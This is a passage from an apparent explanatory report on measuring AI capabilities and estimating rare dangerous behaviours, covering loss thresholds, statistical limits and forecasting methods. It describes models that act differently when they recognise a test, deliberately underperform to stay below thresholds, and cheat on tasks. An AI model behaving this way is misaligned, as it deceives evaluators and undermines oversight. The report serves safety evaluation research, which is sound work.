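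Perplexity has advantages for setting a threshold because it can keep falling after models have solved every task in a suite, and because nobody has to time human experts. But it still depends on the distribution of text it is tested on. Suppose model A has a loss of 0.50 on code and 2.00 on prose, while model B has 0.60 and 1.90. A looks better than B if more than half the tokens are code, and worse if fewer than half are.

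*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) notes that OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on held-out text from its own codebase. Since early 2026, this loss has fallen about seven times faster than from 2022 to 2025. The choice of text was narrow, and some of the faster fall could reflect training data that increasingly resemble OpenAI's code. Results on other kinds of text would help show how much.

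thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the measure but points out that scores also depend on how a model divides text into tokens. If one model divides a passage into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 1.00, and another divides it into 800 with an average of 1.20, the second looks worse per token. Its total loss is 960 to the first model's 1,000, so it actually predicts the passage better. OpenAI changed its token system between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it isn't clear that the published figures correct for this.

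Anthropic's chief science officer responded on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. Kaplan sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes in detail:

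- Loss misses what models learn from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score (137 against 149), so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first.
- Developers can game it. Changes to training can make the loss look worse without making the model weaker, so evading the limit would cost almost nothing.
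- A limit on loss alone would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this stage carries a greater risk that models will depart from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for it, and reports evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

GPT-4.5 and o3 rank in opposite orders on the two measures. Anthropic's index isn't neutral either, because it depends on which benchmarks it combines. Still, the 15.5-point gap between GPT-4o and o1 seems too large to be noise. On Epoch AI's similar public index, Gemini 3 Pro scores 154, with an interval of 151.5 to 158.4.

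OpenAI's own figures support the first objection. As thezvi observes, they show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would hardly have detected the arrival of reasoning models. Kaplan would track loss alongside overall ability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

### When models recognise a test

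All these estimates assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. A model that can distinguish the two may behave differently in each. The test then includes none of the situations evaluators care about most, which are those the model classifies as real.

Suppose model A cheats in 1% of runs when it thinks it is being tested and in 20% otherwise, while model B cheats in 5% of runs either way. If A recognises 90% of tests, it cheats in 2.9% of test runs and looks safer than B. If it also mistakes 10% of real runs for tests, it cheats in 18.1% of real runs.

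More realistic scenarios could correct the error, but adding scenarios with the same telltale signs wouldn't, because A looks safer than B only when A recognises more than about 79% of tests. The ranking therefore depends on how realistic the scenarios are, and when models differ in their ability to spot tests, the evaluation overstates their safety by different amounts.

The main concern in capability tests is that a model will deliberately do worse than it can, because this can hide a dangerous ability and keep the model's score below a threshold that its actual ability exceeds. Cheating is less of a concern because it tends to make a model look more capable than it is, which at worst leads to unnecessary precautions.

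METR looked for strategic underperformance when it evaluated GPT-5. According to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of the model's reasoning helped METR conclude that such underperformance was unlikely, and also detected many cases of cheating. Such a review is informative only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing. METR expected the approach to need considerable work as models improved.

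### How evaluators allow for these problems

Some frameworks set an early warning level below the level defined as unacceptable. A model between the two needs stronger safeguards, and developers suspend work on a model that reaches the upper level until they have reduced the risk. The gap between the levels should reflect the uncertainty of the measurement. For Opus 4.6, the upper end of the interval was 5.5 times the estimated time horizon. With the same relative uncertainty, a developer who wants to be reasonably sure that a model's true horizon is below 40 hours would have to act once the estimate reached about 7 hours.

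At 131 days per doubling, that means acting more than ten months before the estimate reaches 40 hours. Companies with competitors may find this hard to accept, but a more precise test would shorten that lead time. The margin covers only the errors included in the interval, so it doesn't allow for a model that hides its ability or a threat that resembles none of the tasks.

Another response is to combine several suites. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how Anthropic uses a statistical model to place many internal and external benchmarks on one scale and give each AI model a single score, even if it hasn't taken every test. Hardy and colleagues found that broader coverage makes rankings more reliable. But a single score can hide one dangerous strength, and Nguyen and Fithian point out that this index isn't tied to an external unit such as human time. A developer would first have to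 work out what a score of 150 means for the risk of a cyberattack.

Keeping the suites separate and acting on the most worrying result avoids the averaging problem but produces more false alarms. If each of five independent suites has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23%.

Evaluators already rely on expert judgement at many points, such as when they estimate missing human completion times or decide whether a run was cheating. Experts can also use information that task scores don't contain. For GPT-5, OpenAI answered a checklist of METR's questions, and the answers increased METR's confidence that the measured capabilities weren't misleading. Outsiders can't repeat this kind of judgement the way they can rerun a benchmark, and it depends on the developer's answers being complete and accurate.

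## Estimating rare dangerous successes from sampled tasks

A single dangerous ability may barely show in an average score, and a random sample of tasks can miss it altogether. Suppose the dangerous tasks form a small family that makes up 0.1% of a generator's output. The probability that 200 randomly drawn tasks include none of them is

$$0.999^{200} \approx 0.82.$$

An evaluator would need to sample 2,995 tasks for a 95% chance of drawing at least one from the family. Even then, the family would hardly affect the mean, as these two agents show.

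| Agent | Success on ordinary tasks | Success on the dangerous family | Expected mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0% | 59.9% |
| B | 50% | 90% | 50.0% |

Agent A scores almost ten points higher than agent B, but only B is dangerous. Evaluators could reverse CVaR by averaging an agent's scores on its best tasks instead of its worst, but that doesn't help if the sample contains no dangerous tasks.

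### What a run of failures proves

Suppose an agent fails in all of $n$ independent trials. The 95% upper limit on its success rate is the value of $p$ for which such a run has a probability of 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If none of n independently sampled tasks produces a dangerous success, the 95% upper limit on the rate of such successes is about 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. With 300 trials, the limit is about 1%. The same method works for failures. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses it at 90% confidence, where about 45 failure-free episodes are enough to put a simulated robot's failure rate below 5%.

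*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this reasoning to eight sets of prompts that test whether language models produce harmful answers. If a model gives no harmful answers, seven of the eight sets are large enough to establish that its true rate is at most 1%. None can establish a limit of 0.1%, since the largest has only 2,100 prompts. On StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, a model with a true rate of 0.1% would give no harmful answers 73% of the time.

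The limit applies only to the distribution that the evaluator sampled. An agent that always succeeds on the task family that makes up 0.1% of that distribution, and never elsewhere, has an overall success rate of 0.1%. This is well below the 1% limit, but a malicious user who picks tasks from that family would succeed every time. To show that the success rate within the family is below 1%, the evaluator would need about 300 failed trials on tasks from that family.

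The trials also have to be independent. Ten runs on each of 30 tasks make 300 trials, but if the agent either always or never solves a given task, they amount to only 30 independent results. The upper limit is then 9.5%. Even a low success rate per trial may not be reassuring, because an agent with a 0.1% success rate has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

Evaluators can also estimate how much their sample has missed. If four kinds of failure each appear exactly once in 1,000 trials, the classic estimate of the combined probability of all unseen kinds is about 4/1,000. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper limit on this probability that stays valid no matter when the evaluator stops testing. The researchers tried it on 4,961 recorded sessions with coding agents, where they could calculate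 the true probability of the unseen kinds.

### Reweighting the sample

If an evaluator knows how common each task is in the target distribution, they can correct for a different mix in the test. Let $\mu$ be the test distribution and $\nu$ the target distribution. For tasks $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n$ drawn from $\mu$, the estimated score under $\nu$ is

$$\hat S_\nu(A) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\nu(\theta_i)}{\mu(\theta_i)}\, s(A,\theta_i).$$

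The ratio $\nu/\mu$ is the *importance weight*. A task five times as common in the target as in the test counts five times. The estimate equals the true value on average, because multiplying $\mu(\theta)$ by $\nu(\theta)/\mu(\theta)$ gives $\nu(\theta)$.

As with Li's missing questions, reweighting can't help if the generator never produces a task that matters in the target. If the generator produces the task only rarely, the estimate is very noisy. Suppose the dangerous family makes up 20% of the target but only 0.1% of the test, and agent B's true score under the target is 58%. Reweighting gives each dangerous task a weight of 200 and each ordinary task a weight of 0.8. With 200 sampled tasks, the estimate is about 40% if the sample contains no dangerous tasks, and about 140% if it contains exactly one and B solves it.

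Averaging the weights can show that a sample is missing part of the target. The average should be 1, but it is only 0.8 in a sample without family tasks, which make up a fifth of the target. An evaluator who doesn't know that the family exists can't calculate these weights, and so can't use this check.

Importance weights are more useful when the evaluator deliberately tests rare tasks more often. If half of the 200 tasks come from the family, B will solve about 90 of those 100, and the evaluator can estimate its success rate on the family to within a few points. To recover the mean for the original generator, the evaluator weights each family task by 0.002 and each ordinary task by about 2.

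### Finding failures that random testing misses

Oversampling requires knowing which tasks are likely to produce the rare event. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) developed a way to identify such tasks for reinforcement-learning agents that seldom fail. One agent drove a simulated car on randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. Another had to keep a simulated humanoid standing from a random starting pose and failed if the humanoid fell.

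They trained a neural network to predict the risk of failure from the track or the pose. The finished agents failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so the network learned from records of earlier, weaker versions of the same agents. The search then drew many tracks or poses, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

| Task | Episodes with random testing | Episodes with predicted risks |
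|---|---|---|
| Find one driving failure | 1,000 | 5 |
| Find one humanoid failure | 110,000 | 33 |
| Estimate the driving failure rate | 11,000 | 750 |
| Estimate the humanoid failure rate | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The first two rows are medians over five agents. In the last two, the goal was to estimate the true rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence. The humanoid agent had trained for just under 300,000 episodes, and random testing would have needed more episodes than that for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall.

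Estimating a failure rate takes far more episodes than finding one failure, because the sample has to cover every kind of failure. Uesato and colleagues used a network to predict which starting conditions were risky, sampled those conditions more often, and corrected for this with importance weights. Inaccurate predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, provided that every condition in which the agent can fail has some chance of being sampled. But if the network badly underestimates the risk of a condition, a limited sample will often give a failure rate that is too low.

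They also tried to pick the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid agent. Thirty-six never failed in random testing, so those tests couldn't rank them against one another. Choosing by predicted risk instead yielded a version more than three times as reliable.

The method assumes that weaker agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. When the rare event is a dangerous success, it assumes instead that weaker models already succeed occasionally on similar tasks. This assumption is harder to rely on, because an ability that only the newest model has would not show up in earlier models' results.

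### Rare answers from language models

A language model usually samples its answers at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on the 313 StrongREJECT requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most probable next word. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

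The number of samples per request can change which model looks safer. With few samples, a Llama model gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did, but after 1,000 samples per request, it gave harmful answers to more. The ranking at 1,000 samples is more relevant if users can repeat a request thousands of times.

To avoid drawing so many samples, Angell and colleagues altered each model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common. They sampled from the altered model and weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Their estimates required 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling and generally matched its results. The method requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators of commercial models usually don't have.

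Even a precise estimate of the risk from one prompt may not help much in predicting the risk from another. Angell and colleagues had another model reword the requests without trying to bypass safeguards, and the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. In one case it rose from about one in a million to 19%.

### Breaking a rare event into steps

An alternative is to divide a rare event into a series of more common ones. If an event has a probability of one in a million, it may be possible to define six stages, each reached by one in ten of the samples that reached the stage before. The method keeps the samples that reach each stage and makes varied copies of them for the next. The estimate is the product of the six shares of samples that advanced.

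*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used this technique on very small language models to estimate how often a particular word would be the most probable next one. The true probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Earlier methods that searched for suitable inputs often found none and returned an estimate of zero.

Parulekar and Liu's method was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. But an older method that tends to overestimate could do better when underestimates counted much more, as they might in a safety audit.

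Two other recent methods also concentrate testing where the rare event is more likely:

- Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, shift samples towards partly written answers that look likely to end in the rare event. They need no altered model.
- Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated how often prompts make 12 models use excessive computing resources, with as few as 200 evaluations. Their probabilities apply to an artificial distribution of prompts that they define with the help of another model. Real users' prompts may differ.

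For agents, the stages can be milestones in a long task. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) re-examines a 2024 evaluation by Phuong and colleagues, who tested whether models could carry out steps towards spreading on their own. In one task with four milestones, two Gemini models attempted each milestone ten times from a prepared starting point and failed every time. Phuong and colleagues combined these results into an upper limit of less than one in 2,700 on the probability of completing the whole task. Ten failed attempts at the whole task would have given a limit of about 31% at the same 97.5% level.

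The much lower figure comes from multiplying four small probabilities. This treats the milestones as independent beforehand, although an agent that can do one may well be able to do the others. The prepared starting points may also differ from the situations an agent would reach by itself. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* cites evidence from Højmark and colleagues (2024) that milestone estimates can understate success on complete tasks.

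### Forecasting from the most dangerous prompts

Anthropic points out that evaluators may test thousands of prompts, while a deployed model may receive billions of queries a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to extrapolate from the smaller set to the larger one. They gave each query a probability $p$ that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Even if no answer in the test shows it, some queries have a higher $p$ than others, and the highest values indicate how high $p$ may be in a larger set.

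The forecast works as follows.

1. Convert each probability into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$.
2. Take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it.
3. Extend the line to the share that corresponds to the size of the deployment, such as one in 100,000.

On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries divides $-\log_{10} p$ by the same factor. Suppose the top 1% of queries start at a probability of one in a million and the top 0.1% at one in 10,000. Then $-\log_{10} p$ falls from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 twice more gives 2.67 and 1.78, so the forecast probability for the riskiest query is about 0.2% among 10,000 queries and 1.7% among 100,000.

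In the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous substances. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries, for two Claude models and their base versions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some errors were very large.

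Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed answer, which takes little compute but misses other harmful answers. A smaller experiment sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and its forecasts were off by a factor of only 1.5 on average. The researchers also forecast how 100,000 sets of instructions would affect a model's choices in multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. These forecasts were fairly accurate too, but a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it would do as an agent.

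The forecasts assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Users who change their approach after each refusal break this assumption. The simulated deployments were also at most 1,000 times as large as the tests, so the experiments don't show whether the line stays straight up to billions of queries.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, analysed when the method goes wrong. It tends to overestimate the worst case, which is the safer error. But it can badly underestimate the worst case if the test misses a rare family of cases with a high failure rate, because the line then describes only the ordinary cases. In one example, where a language model guarded a password, the forecast for the worst prompt corresponded to a 35% chance that the model would reveal the password, while the true figure was 93%.

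They also built a grid world where 0.15% of layouts were full of traps. A test contained 0.15 such layouts on average, so about 86% of tests would contain none. Additional training made the agent's failures easier to forecast and cut its worst-case regret by more than two-thirds. However, the training tasks included trap layouts, so this approach doesn't solve the problem of a family of layouts that nobody has thought of.

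### Random samples or targeted search

A random sample of real use gives the most direct estimate of how often something will happen. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the last answer, and had a new OpenAI model write a replacement. They measured the rates of misbehaviour in the new answers and later compared them with the rates in actual use.

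They also compared their method with tests built from prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour. In 13 cases, the rate of a type of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a new model's release. The random sample correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. In one category, the difficult prompts produced no failures in either of two successive models, while the rate in real use rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 answers.

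For GPT-5.4, estimates from the random sample were no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The largest error was a factor of 21, mostly because the simulation didn't reproduce the real software environment closely enough. The simulated conversations did look realistic to GPT-5.2, which classified 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and almost all conventional tests, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

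Random sampling still misses very rare events. Williams and colleagues calculated that with about 700,000 samples they would notice new kinds of misbehaviour down to a rate of about 0.003%. This assumes that there are at most ten new kinds and that their audit detects every kind that appears at least ten times. A sample of one million conversations has a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in ten million. OpenAI therefore continues to recommend targeted searches for rare risks.

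A search can show that a dangerous success is possible but not how common such successes are, because the number of attempts needed to find one depends on the effort put into each attempt. In Uesato and colleagues' humanoid experiment, the search needed a median of 173 episodes to find a fall when it compared 1,000 poses before each episode, 33 when it compared 10,000, and 11 when it compared 100,000. The agents and their failure rates were the same each time.

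A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. The rule of three doesn't apply, because the attempts aren't independent draws from the target distribution. As Jones and colleagues note, a search can look in the wrong place or stop too early. It can also find examples so unusual that they would never come up in practice.

Search and random sampling work best in sequence. If a search uncovers a family of dangerous tasks, the evaluator can draw 100 tasks from it at random and measure the agent's success rate. If the agent succeeds on 90% of them, and the family accounts for one in 1,000 real requests, ordinary use would produce about 900 dangerous successes per million requests. An attacker who requests only tasks from that family would succeed about 90% of the time.
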